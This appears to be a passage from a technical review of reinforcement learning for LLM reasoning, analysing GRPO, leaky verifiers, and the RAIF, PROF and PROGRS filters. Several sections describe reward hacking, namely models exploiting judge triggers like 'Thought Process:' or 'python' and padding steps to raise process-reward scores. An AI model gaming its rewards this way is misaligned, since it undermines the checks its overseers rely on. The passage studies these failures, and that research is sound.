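When valid attempts pass more often than flawed ones ($c > e$), their average advantage is positive and that of flawed attempts is negative, so the update makes valid reasoning more likely. For example, suppose 20% of attempts are valid, and valid attempts pass 90% of the time while flawed ones pass 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the average advantage is +1.46 for valid attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. The model improves even though almost a third of passing answers (8 in 26) come from flawed reasoning.

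This does not contradict Ye and colleagues, because the theorem concerns the average over all flawed attempts, including the many that fail. In the same example, each flawed attempt that passes gets an advantage of +1.69, the same as a valid attempt that passes.

Some kinds of flawed reasoning can become more common even when the average advantage of flawed reasoning is negative. If a particular shortcut passes with probability $s$, its average advantage is $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, which is positive whenever the shortcut passes more often than the group as a whole. In the example, a rare shortcut that works 60% of the time would get about +0.78. As the model improves, the mean rises, and once it exceeds 60%, the update starts to make the shortcut less likely. Training therefore removes unreliable shortcuts but can keep reliable ones.

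On instruction-following tasks, the pressure toward careful reasoning may be weak. Suppose careful reasoning passes 90% of the time, a mere paraphrase of the request passes 75% of the time, and 20% of attempts are again careful. The theorem still applies, but the average advantage of careful reasoning falls from +1.46 to +0.29. If the paraphrase passes as often as careful reasoning does, the advantage disappears.

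Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the Logic Prior can fail. A base model may have learned biases or falsehoods that happen to lead to right answers, and GRPO would then reinforce them. Their proof also simplifies GRPO's update by omitting clipping and the averaging over response length, which gives each token in a short response more weight than each token in a long one.

### Counting a success only when the reasoning is right

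Their experiments respond to an objection to RLVR. Earlier studies had found that a base model often catches up with its trained version on Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gets the right answer, as $K$ grows. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model faster at finding solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues reply that a base model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. One problem from AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and then misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but it still reached the correct answer, 480.

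They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet this standard, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the probability that $K$ responses drawn at random from the $G$ include none of the $D$ good ones. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked the reasoning in each chain of thought three times. Wen and colleagues reported results when requiring approval from at least one check, a majority, or all three. They also inspected some disputed cases by hand.

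They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning also gained no clear advantage from training on AIME at large $K$, even on CoT-Pass@K.

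In a further test that did not rely on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on chains of thought from different stages of training and measured its accuracy on AIME. Chains of thought from later stages produced higher accuracy, and those from the finished model brought the base model close to the finished model's single-attempt accuracy. This was true even of chains of thought in which the judge had found errors, so reasoning judged flawed can still reflect a real improvement.

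Figures from Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of correct responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in only 8% of correct test responses after plain GRPO training. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 23.4% to 49.9%. If the audit rates apply to these averages and valid reasoning always reaches the right answer, a rough estimate is that the share of valid attempts rose from 17% to 46% while $e$ stayed at about 7%. On that estimate, accuracy rose because the model reasoned validly more often, not because flawed attempts reached the right answer more often. The estimate is only indicative, since the two audits may have covered different problems.

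Results on the training questions are less favourable. Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO training and looked at the questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge accepted the reasoning in about 70% of the correct responses to a typical question in this group. Since nearly every attempt passes and about 30% are flawed, the flawed attempts must also pass nearly every time. On these questions $e$ has therefore risen close to 1, and the gap between $c$ and $e$ that the theorem depends on has almost closed. The responses in each group then all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Wen and colleagues concede that a reward based on answers alone may be unable to remove the remaining flaws.

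Some of that 30% may come from the judge's mistakes, and the judge's prompt also counts missing steps as a fault. Even so, both sides seem to agree that outcome rewards improve reasoning for a while but stop improving it before all of it is sound.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

In the cases so far, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. A verifier can also accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive too. Studies of wrong answers that verifiers accept can therefore suggest what rewarding flawed reasoning might do.

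False-positive rates vary widely with the verifier. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report a false-positive rate of 0% for a rule-based checker and 33.6% for a language model acting as judge. A weak judge wrongly approved 10.3% of requirements for medical answers and 19.8% for scientific answers. This matters for instruction-following tasks, where a judge model usually has to assess whatever a program can't count.

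Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what such errors do in training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data. It used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. The original tests are leaky, meaning that they accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. Persistent errors like these keep rewarding the same mistakes, whereas random errors tend to average out over training.

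Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests as the reward and the other with the extra tests. Everything else was identical, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. The leaky original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 held-out tasks, where the model trained with the stricter reward was only 0.20 points ahead. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference.

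Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that may have been wrong.

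Zhang argues that this did so little harm because the leaky tests selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Among programs that passed the leaky tests, 9 of 11 recurring errors were at least as common in those from untrained models as in those from trained models. The share of false positives among rewarded programs also stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one, Llama-3.2-1B, the comparison could easily have missed a modest rise.

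All of these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short tasks. The study also measured whether programs passed, not how the models arrived at them. It is good evidence that some persistent false positives do little harm to accuracy, but it doesn't show that the reasoning stayed sound.

Other false positives are far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. In another case, phrases that usually open a piece of reasoning easily fooled the judge model, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. This fits the formula for shortcuts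 above. If a phrase passes every time, responses that use it score above the group mean until the whole group uses it. In the arithmetic experiment, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### What would reconcile the findings

The findings are compatible if the effect of training on a flawed pattern depends on how reliably the pattern passes and whether the model can repeat it across prompts. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly isolated mistakes. For the most common persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single habit to strengthen. Flawed mathematical reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so outcome rewards discourage it until the model answers nearly every training question correctly.

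Shallow reasoning about instructions is closer to a habit: a model can paraphrase any request and then answer, and on many prompts this passes about as often as real analysis. Unlike the word "python", the habit does not make the answers wrong, so accuracy on similar prompts need not fall. Errors would appear on prompts where the condition has the opposite outcome, such as a French text after a long run of English ones.

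A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same instructions, one with the ordinary outcome reward and the other with no credit for flawed-correct responses. Human reviewers would check a sample of the reasoning throughout training to estimate $a$, $c$ and $e$ for each constraint structure, and researchers would then test both copies on prompts where the usual shortcut fails. If Wen and colleagues' account carries over to instructions, the first copy's reasoning should keep improving as long as its groups contain both passes and failures, and the two copies should end up similar. If shallow reasoning passes nearly as often as careful reasoning, the first copy should score well on familiar prompts but fall behind the second on prompts where the shortcut fails.

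## How can a filter test whether reasoning helped the answer?

One way to test whether a chain of thought (CoT) helped is to remove it and see whether the answers get worse. Li and colleagues used that comparison on finished models to decide when a model should reason. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin and colleagues build it into training. For each prompt, they sample answers with and without reasoning and use the scores to determine whether the group may influence the update. They call this filter "superior CoT enforcement" and the training method RAIF.

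### The instructions and their scores

The filter only works if a verifier can score each constraint separately. Existing data had too few varied instructions of this kind, so Qin and colleagues generated about 13,000. They started with requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, an older instruction data set, and tagged the requests by topic and task to get a varied selection. They added some constraints from templates, each with a Python check attached. A language model wrote others, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the answer is in the tone of Confucius. They then combined the pieces into And, Chain and Selection structures.

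Instructions made this way can be contradictory. One required a very short response with four sections. Qin and colleagues ruled out conflicting template combinations, used a language model to check for seven common faults, and discarded instructions whose sample response failed the checks. During training, they mixed the instructions with an equal share of math problems from DeepScaleR, a public dataset.

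The reward outlined in the first section has two parts. The format reward is +1 or −1 for the layout, and the accuracy reward depends on the active constraints alone. If $n$ constraints are active and the answer meets $m$ of them, then

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } m = n \\ m/n & \text{if } 0 < m < n \\ -2 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

In the middle line, partial credit is read as the share of constraints met. The paper's printed formula could also mean the number met, but then meeting three of four constraints would earn 3 points, more than the 2 points for meeting all four, which can't be the intention.

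The score jumps most at the two ends of the scale. With three active constraints, meeting the first adds 2.33 points, the second adds 0.33, and the third adds 1.33. A response that meets none therefore dominates its group's average.

### The comparison, step by step

For each prompt, the filter works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of responses in the usual way, with reasoning before the answer.
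2. The same model writes an equal number of responses to the same prompt without reasoning. The trainer supplies the markers that open and close the reasoning, with only blank lines between them, so that the model goes straight to the answer.
3. The verifier gives every answer on both sides an accuracy reward.
4. The trainer compares the best reasoned answer with the worst unreasoned one. If the best reasoned answer scores at least as high, the group goes into the update. Otherwise the trainer skips the prompt, which can be used again once the model does better on it.

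Writing $R_i$ for the accuracy rewards with reasoning and $\hat{R}_i$ for those without, the condition for keeping a group is

$$\max_i R_i \;\geq\; \min_i \hat{R}_i$$

In the published objective, the unreasoned responses appear only in this condition, so the model doesn't learn from them. (Qin and colleagues also write that completions with empty reasoning make it easier for the model to comply with the format early in training. That is hard to square with the objective, unless the released program uses those completions in some further way.)

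The comparison takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate a second set of answers without reasoning. On ComplexBench, the untrained 7B model's answers were about five times as long as its reasoning, so the second set adds more than 80% to the text it has to generate.

### Four rollouts on each side

When the earlier instruction about translating or summarising is applied to the English report about the bridge, three constraints are active: exactly two sentences, fewer than 50 words, and no "however". Suppose the model writes four responses with reasoning and four without, all correctly formatted.

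One reasoned rollout follows the wrong branch and produces a long list of points containing "however", so it meets none of the constraints. Two others write three sentences totaling 60 words and avoid "however". The last meets the sentence and wording constraints but uses 55 words. Without reasoning, three answers meet every constraint and the fourth uses "however".

| | Accuracy rewards | Mean |
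|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | −2, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | −0.17 |
| Without reasoning | 2/3, 2, 2, 2 | 1.67 |

The model clearly did better on this prompt without reasoning. But the group still passes the filter because the best answer with reasoning and the worst answer without it both scored 2/3.

GRPO then scores the reasoned rollouts against one another, giving them advantages of −1.72, +0.47, +0.47 and +0.78. The update makes three faulty responses and the reasoning that led to them more likely, even though the model could have answered this prompt perfectly three times out of four without reasoning first.

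If the careless unreasoned answer had also left out "however", all four would have scored 2, the best reasoned score would have fallen short, and the trainer would have skipped the prompt. Whether the trainer used the reasoned group therefore depended on one word in an answer outside that group.

### What the rule can remove

The accuracy reward has a maximum of 2, which a rollout earns by meeting every active constraint. If at least one reasoned rollout does this, no rollout without reasoning can score higher, so the group passes the filter automatically.

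The filter therefore never removes a shallow response that earns full marks. In the group of eight from the first section, three answers passed after a mere paraphrase and one after real analysis. The filter keeps the whole group, and all four passing rollouts get the same advantage as before.

A similar exemption applies at the bottom of the scale. The lowest accuracy reward is −2, so a group passes the filter if even one unreasoned answer meets none of the requirements, however bad the reasoned answers are.

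The rule can therefore drop a group only if no reasoned answer is fully compliant and every unreasoned answer meets at least one constraint. When the prompt has a single active constraint, dropping a group has almost no effect on training. Scores are then either 2 or −2, so every reasoned answer in a dropped group failed. Their accuracy rewards are all equal, so only differences in format could have produced an advantage in GRPO.

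The filter still has a narrower but useful purpose. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so when all the answers are poor, the least poor ones still get positive advantages. If the model can do better than all of them without reasoning, the filter stops the update from reinforcing those answers. Qin and colleagues describe this benefit, saying that the filter isolates prompts on which shallow reasoning damages the answer, so that flawed reasoning doesn't receive a misleading reward.

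They also make much stronger claims. They describe every retained chain of thought as "causally linked" to better performance, and they write in the conference version of the paper that the mechanism "only selects responses with deep, true reasoning". Neither claim follows from the rule, because a retained group can contain chains that made the answer worse, as the example shows, or chains that made no difference, since a tie is enough to pass.

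The word "causally" has some basis, though, because the two sets of answers come from the same model and prompt and differ only in whether the model reasoned. This is a proper experiment, and the difference between the two means estimates the effect of reasoning on that prompt. But comparing the best answer with the worst discards nearly all of this information, and even a perfect estimate for the prompt would not show which of the eight chains had helped.

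### Stricter rules

Comparing the two means is the obvious alternative. It would drop the group in the example, with −0.17 against 1.67.

A calculation shows how far apart the two rules are. Suppose that a prompt has one active constraint, that the model meets it 90% of the time without reasoning and only 20% of the time with it, and that there are eight independent samples on each side. The published rule drops the group only if all eight reasoned answers fail and all eight unreasoned ones pass:

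$$0.8^8 \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.07$$

The filter keeps the group 93% of the time, even though reasoning lowered the model's score by 70 percentage points. A comparison of means would keep it about 0.1% of the time.

The stricter rule would also drop some groups by mistake. If the model passes 80% of the time with or without reasoning, chance puts the reasoned mean below the unreasoned one in about 37% of cases. The trainer would lose more than a third of the prompts that need no intervention, and some of those might contain a good chain of thought to learn from. Adding a margin, so that a group is dropped only if the reasoned mean is lower by, say, half a point, would reduce these losses. Qin and colleagues do not report testing any of these alternatives, so it is unknown whether a stricter filter would have trained a better model. Early in training, when reasoning hurts on most prompts, it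 might have left too few to train on.

Another problem with the published rule is that larger groups make it more permissive. It compares the best score among the reasoned samples with the worst score among the unreasoned ones, and additional samples can only raise the first and lower the second. With the 64 rollouts per prompt that *DeepSeekMath* used, the filter would hardly ever drop anything. A comparison of means becomes more accurate with more samples.

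Verifier errors also make the filter more likely to keep a group. Suppose that all eight unreasoned answers deserve full marks, but the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one on one constraint. There is then a 34% chance that at least one of the eight loses its full score, which lowers the threshold for the reasoned answers.

Any rule that compares whole groups gives equal credit to a shallow paraphrase and a careful analysis in the same group. To separate them, a trainer would have to hold each chain fixed, sample several answers from it, and compare their average score with that of answers produced without reasoning. If unreasoned answers pass 75% of the time, a paraphrase whose answers also pass 75% of the time added nothing, while an analysis whose answers pass 95% of the time helped. Sampling four answers from each of eight chains takes 32 answers per prompt instead of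 eight.

The test would still not show whether the analysis in a chain of thought helped if the chain also contains a finished draft, as the careful chain in the running example does. The model will produce good answers by copying the draft, so the score would show only that the chain as a whole was useful.

### Learning from an expert alongside

The second addition in RAIF is behaviour cloning, the imitation of expert responses introduced in the first section. For each prompt $x$ with expert response $\tilde{y}$, training also minimises

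$$-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the expert response.

Qin and colleagues give several reasons for using expert text. The model learns the required format sooner, so the verifier can extract and score its answers from early on. A model that follows instructions poorly has an organised line of thought to copy. The expert text also counters a kind of reward hacking specific to instruction following, in which responses satisfy the constraints but read badly. A sentence forced to include three keywords and avoid a fourth may pass every check and still be clumsy, and the reward doesn't penalise that. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this only in a general way, whereas the expert text gives the model an example of a fluent, compliant answer.

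Qin and colleagues intend the two additions to work together. The filter holds back prompts on which the model's own reasoning makes the answer worse, giving the model time to learn how the expert reasons.

### What the filter added

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each addition alone, with both, and with neither to separate their effects. All the trained models reasoned before answering. The average in the last column below leaves out FB-Bench because its scores vary so much that they distort the average.

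| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without FB-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 72.58 | 74.79 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.28 | 72.56 |
| Trained on mathematics only | 72.12 | 74.49 |
| Both kinds of data, neither addition | 67.87 | 69.59 |
| Both kinds of data, filter | 71.15 | 73.62 |
| Both kinds of data, cloning | 72.05 | 74.65 |
| Both kinds of data, filter and cloning | 73.44 | 74.94 |

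Training on mathematics alone brought the reasoning model almost level with direct answers. When Qin and colleagues added the complex instructions and rewarded the answers without further precautions, the average fell to 67.87 (fourth row), slightly below where it had started. Outcome rewards on instructions seem to have undone the benefit of the mathematics training.

The filter recovered 3.28 points of this, its best result, which fits the idea that the damage came from reinforcing the least bad of many poor answers. But the improvement was uneven. Scores rose by 18 points on CFBench, a broad test of constraint following, and by about 10 on FollowBench, which adds constraints level by level, but fell by almost 8 on InfoBench. On ComplexBench, the benchmark that tests constraint structures, the model did slightly worse with the filter (75.62) than without it (76.34).

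When the model already had expert responses to copy, the filter raised the average score by only 1.39 points, and the gain came from different benchmarks. ComplexBench rose from 75.68 to 77.40 and FB-Bench from 56.47 to 64.45, while the other five scores changed by at most 0.01.

That agreement is strange, because two separately trained models should differ by at least a few prompts on most benchmarks. The two IFEval scores in the table, 70.06 and 70.05, evidently reflect the same number of correct responses, since 379 out of 541 prompts is about 70.055%, which becomes 70.06 when rounded and 70.05 when truncated. Perhaps some of the figures in the two rows come from a single model. Qin and colleagues do not comment on the match. Until someone repeats the comparison, the 1.39 points are weak evidence that the filter helps once cloning is in place, and over four-fifths of them come from FB-Bench.

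The ablation gives one score for each configuration and does not show how much scores vary between runs, which also makes the comparison with direct answers less certain. Only the model with both additions beat the untrained model answering directly, by 0.86 points, or 0.15 if FB-Bench is left out. For the 7B model, then, RAIF mostly recovered the performance that the model had lost by reasoning, and added little beyond what it could do without reasoning.

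More mathematics may have mattered more than the filter. Another run, with both additions and five parts mathematics to one part instructions, averaged 73.18 across all seven benchmarks. Its FB-Bench score dropped to 46.41, but its average on the other six was 77.65, almost three points better than direct answers and the highest in the ablation. Qin and colleagues note that a run with the full mathematics set had not yet converged when they stopped.

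### Results with other models

The gains were much larger for small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 50.61 when answering directly and 62.35 after RAIF. It gained almost 20 points on FollowBench, 19 on FB-Bench and 13 on ComplexBench, but fell from 45.28 to 44.91 on IFEval. Imitation alone could produce much of the average gain, because fine-tuning on expert responses reached 59.67. It also raised the IFEval score to 65.61, about 20 points above the score after RAIF.

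Qin and colleagues call the trained 1.5B model comparable to an 8B model. That holds if the 8B models reason before answering, but when they answer directly, Ministral-8B is about 6 points ahead of the 1.5B model and Llama-3.1-8B about 5.

Two 1.5B models that had learned to reason at length from a stronger model gained about 10.5 and 5 points. A 7B model of the same kind gained 0.62 points, and Ministral-8B gained 0.10 points over its direct answers.

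Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 67.01 to 4.06, and its InfoBench score fell from 71.52 to 0.51. Qin and colleagues report that the model kept producing endless thoughts that ignored the required format, and suspect that its pretraining made it a poor starting point. The results table in the released code's documentation omits this model.

The filter could have done little to prevent the collapse, because it compares two outputs of the same model, and both can get worse together. As the model's output degenerates, its answers without reasoning probably fail too, and one complete failure among them is enough for the group to pass the filter.

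Qin and colleagues tested the model on IFBench, using constraints it had not met in training, and conclude that the method generalises. They contrast the method with Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models that also used reinforcement learning on constraints. Tülu 3 rewarded only constraints that code can check, all in And structures, and its models answered without reasoning first. In the conference version, Qin and colleagues argue that this limits how well Tülu 3 transfers to new constraints.

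Some transfer is plausible because RAIF trains on a wider range of constraints. But in the comparison with Tülu 3, the data, reward and optimiser differ as well as the reasoning, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning is what transfers. Results on older benchmarks are another reason for caution. On IFEval, which uses simple, countable constraints, the trained 7B model scored 70.06, lower than the 72.82 its untrained counterpart scored when answering directly.

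### What changed in the reasoning

Training lengthened the 7B model's average chain of thought on ComplexBench from 80 tokens to 299, which is enough to go through the branches of an instruction. Words that mark steps, such as "first", "next" and "finally", became more frequent on ComplexBench and CFBench. On simpler instructions, models that already reasoned at length used these words slightly less because their responses got shorter. So the models seem to have adjusted their effort somewhat to the task. However, the expert responses would have taught the model to write this way whether or not it worked anything out.

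Scores by constraint structure are better evidence. The middle column here repeats the test with human-made breakdowns, for comparison.

| Structure | Untrained, direct | Untrained, with breakdown | After RAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 85.85 | 84.27 | 86.57 |
| Chain | 70.96 | 73.18 | 76.18 |
| Selection | 65.67 | 70.49 | 69.16 |
| Selection and Chain | 62.68 | 65.85 | 63.03 |

If training had taught the model to sort out which requirements apply, it should gain little on the And structure and more on the others. It did gain more on Chain and Selection. On Selection, the trained model closed almost three-quarters of the gap between its performance when answering directly and its performance when a person divides up the instruction, and it had to divide the instruction itself.

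The pattern is less consistent within the categories, which ComplexBench also divides by depth of nesting. For Selection instructions, the trained model lost about 4 points at one level of nesting, gained 7 at two levels, and lost 3 at three. For instructions that combine Selection and Chain, it lost 5 points at two levels and gained 5 at three. An ability to trace conditions through an instruction should produce more consistent results. Some of these categories may contain too few instructions for stable scores.

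For the 7B model, the share of prompts that pass the filter fell at first and then rose steadily, as did the total reward. Qin and colleagues interpret this as the transition from shallow to deep reasoning. The early fall probably also occurred because chat models new to reasoning leave stray markup in their answers. A filled-in blank avoids that problem, so reasoned answers could lose the comparison for that reason alone.

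The later rise in the share of groups that pass is also ambiguous, because the same model writes both sets of answers and changes throughout training. If it learns to plan in the chain of thought, its answers may get worse when the trainer blanks out that planning, and more groups will pass even if the reasoned answers don't improve. The rising reward suggests that the reasoned answers did improve, but it doesn't show how much of the trend is due to them. If the untrained model wrote the unreasoned answers once, before training, a rising share would have to come from improvement in the reasoned answers, and the trainer wouldn't need to sample a new unreasoned set each time.

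In the sample outputs in the paper's appendix, some responses break constraints that their own reasoning had correctly identified. One reasons about a ban on commas and then uses them, and another includes a forbidden word. The filter uses only the answer's score, and no comparison of scores would distinguish these responses from ones whose reasoning missed the constraint.

*PARIF* (2026), a later method for training models to follow instructions, addresses this gap. Training has two stages, and the second uses a variant of GRPO, Decoupled-GRPO, to make the answer more consistent with the reasoning before it. Trained on 26,000 instructions, a 7B model improved on the original by an average of 21.25% across six instruction-following tasks. This is a relative gain, so it isn't comparable with RAIF's gains, which are in points. Consistency also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, since a model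 that wrongly reasons its way into the French branch for an English text and then translates the text accordingly is still consistent.

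## How can a filter judge the reasoning steps?

Scoring the reasoning text itself lets a trainer choose among the rollouts within a group, which the comparison by Qin and colleagues doesn't allow. A process reward model (PRM) can score each step, or a language model can judge the whole chain of thought. Both make mistakes, so the trainer also has to decide how much weight to give the scores.

### Choosing among correct rollouts

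The process consistency filter (PROF) of Ye and colleagues keeps rollouts on which the verifier and the PRM agree. For each prompt, the trainer samples $n$ rollouts but uses only $m$ of them in the update. In the main experiments, $n$ is 8 and $m$ is 4.

The verifier gives each rollout an outcome $o_i$ of +1 or −1, and the PRM scores each of its $H_i$ steps. The trainer then computes a consistency score:

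$$c_i = o_i\left[\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i} r_i^h - \lambda\, I_i\right]$$

Here $r_i^h$ is the score of step $h$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the rollout has only one step or at least 30 steps, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10. Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty moves such a rollout to the bottom of the correct group. Without the penalty, a response could rank first by confidently stating the answer in one line or by adding many easy steps.

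The trainer ranks correct and incorrect rollouts separately and removes enough of each to leave the two classes as balanced as possible. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect rollouts, the number of correct ones to remove is

$$k_+ = \min\left(n-m,\ \left\lceil \frac{(n_+-n_-)+(n-m)}{2} \right\rceil\right)$$

and the remaining removals come from the incorrect group. (If correct rollouts are very rare, the formula gives a negative number, which presumably means zero.)

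Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct. Then $n_+-n_-$ and $n-m$ are both 4, so all four removals come from the correct group. The average step scores of the six are 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, but the first rollout has only one step, so the penalty lowers its score to −9.03. The trainer keeps the rollouts at 0.96 and 0.93 along with both incorrect ones. Because only two correct rollouts can be kept, the ones at 0.90 and 0.85 are removed even though they may be sound.

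The filter has less choice when few rollouts are correct. If only two of the eight are correct, the filter keeps both, however bad their reasoning is. It chooses among correct rollouts only when there are at least three.

PROF has two main variants, which differ in how they treat incorrect rollouts. Suppose a group has four correct and four incorrect rollouts, and the filter must drop two of each. Both variants drop the two lowest-scoring correct rollouts. PROF-POS drops two incorrect rollouts at random, while PROF-BOTH drops the two incorrect rollouts with the highest-scoring steps, so that the update doesn't penalise their valid steps.

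### Accuracy

Ye and colleagues trained three models on NuminaMath, a collection of nearly 860,000 mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen family. They compared PROF with plain GRPO and with a blend that adds the PRM scores to the outcome reward. These are the average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
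|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The best PROF variant beat GRPO by 1.8 to 3 points on each model, while blending always did worse than GRPO. The 7B model's gain was uneven across benchmarks. Its score rose from 64.4 to 70.9 on AMC 2023, a contest set of only 40 problems, but fell from 20.6 to 17.5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The average gain on the three larger benchmarks was 1.9 points, so the result doesn't depend on the two small sets. The table does not show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

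The Llama results suggest that PROF-BOTH depends more on the PRM than PROF-POS does. The PRM was trained on text from Qwen models, which differs from Llama's. When PROF-BOTH used the PRM's scores to select incorrect rollouts as well as correct ones, accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's. Ye and colleagues recommend PROF-POS when the PRM is weak or wasn't trained on text like the model's, because PROF-POS doesn't use noisy scores to select incorrect rollouts.

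A much smaller PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did almost as well on the 7B model, where PROF-POS reached 51.0 and PROF-BOTH 50.5. This suggests the method can work with less compute, but it also raises the question of how much the quality of the step scores matters.

### Why adding the scores to the reward failed

During blended training, the model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of next token are, quickly fell towards zero, while its responses kept getting longer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average PRM score.

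If a filter averages the step scores, a model can raise its score by repeating high-scoring steps. Four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average of 0.70. If the model restates the first step six times and each copy scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.82, although the solution is no better. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which compares ways of grading reasoning, found the same weakness when grading finished models. Phi-4-Reasoning repeated steps that were each valid on their own, so it ranked first on mathematics under a process reward model but eighth under a measure that penalised repetition.

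An average can also hide a single fatal error. If 19 steps score 0.95 and one scores 0, the average is still 0.90. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, the weakest model scored about 23% below the top model under an averaging PRM, but about 52% below it on a stricter measure of reasoning structure. Ye and colleagues nevertheless got better results from the average than from the lowest step score (51.7 against 50.9). Using the lowest score would catch the fatal error, but a single mistake by the PRM could also give a good solution a low score.

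PROF uses the same average, so padding can still help a correct rollout pass the filter, though it doesn't increase the reward. The 30-step limit also keeps padding from helping indefinitely.

When every answer in a group is correct, normalising the blended reward as GRPO does turns tiny differences in PRM scores into full-sized advantages. Four correct rollouts with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, however small the weight on the PRM, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Under PROF, all four get the same reward and so have an advantage of zero.

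Selecting too strongly by PRM score can still lower accuracy. Ye and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 4 to 16 and always kept four. As the number grew, accuracy rose and then fell, which they interpret as a trade-off between better reasoning and reward hacking. The accuracy of PROF-POS began to fall later, beyond 12 rollouts.

Blending can also be made safer. PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), keeps PRM scores in the update but first subtracts the average score of the group's incorrect rollouts from each incorrect rollout's score. Correct rollouts keep their full PRM scores. In the paper's example, a solution to an optimisation problem wrongly assumes that all four variables are equal, but its steps are otherwise tidy, so it scores 0.736. The incorrect rollouts in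 its group average 0.643, so its bonus is 0.093. PROGRS adds a weighted version of this bonus to the ordinary advantage. It also lowers a rollout's score when neighbouring steps get very different scores.

With eight rollouts per prompt, PROGRS averaged 35.6% across six mathematics benchmarks on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 30.7% for training on outcomes alone. Without the subtraction, its average was 32.2%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below the outcome-only model. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces the variance of the update and leaves its expected value unchanged. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every rollout, but they subtract it only from incorrect ones. Incorrect rollouts have an average PRM score of about 0.56, which, without the subtraction, acts as a bonus that pushes the model towards wrong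 answers. Removing this bonus is probably the main reason the subtraction helps.

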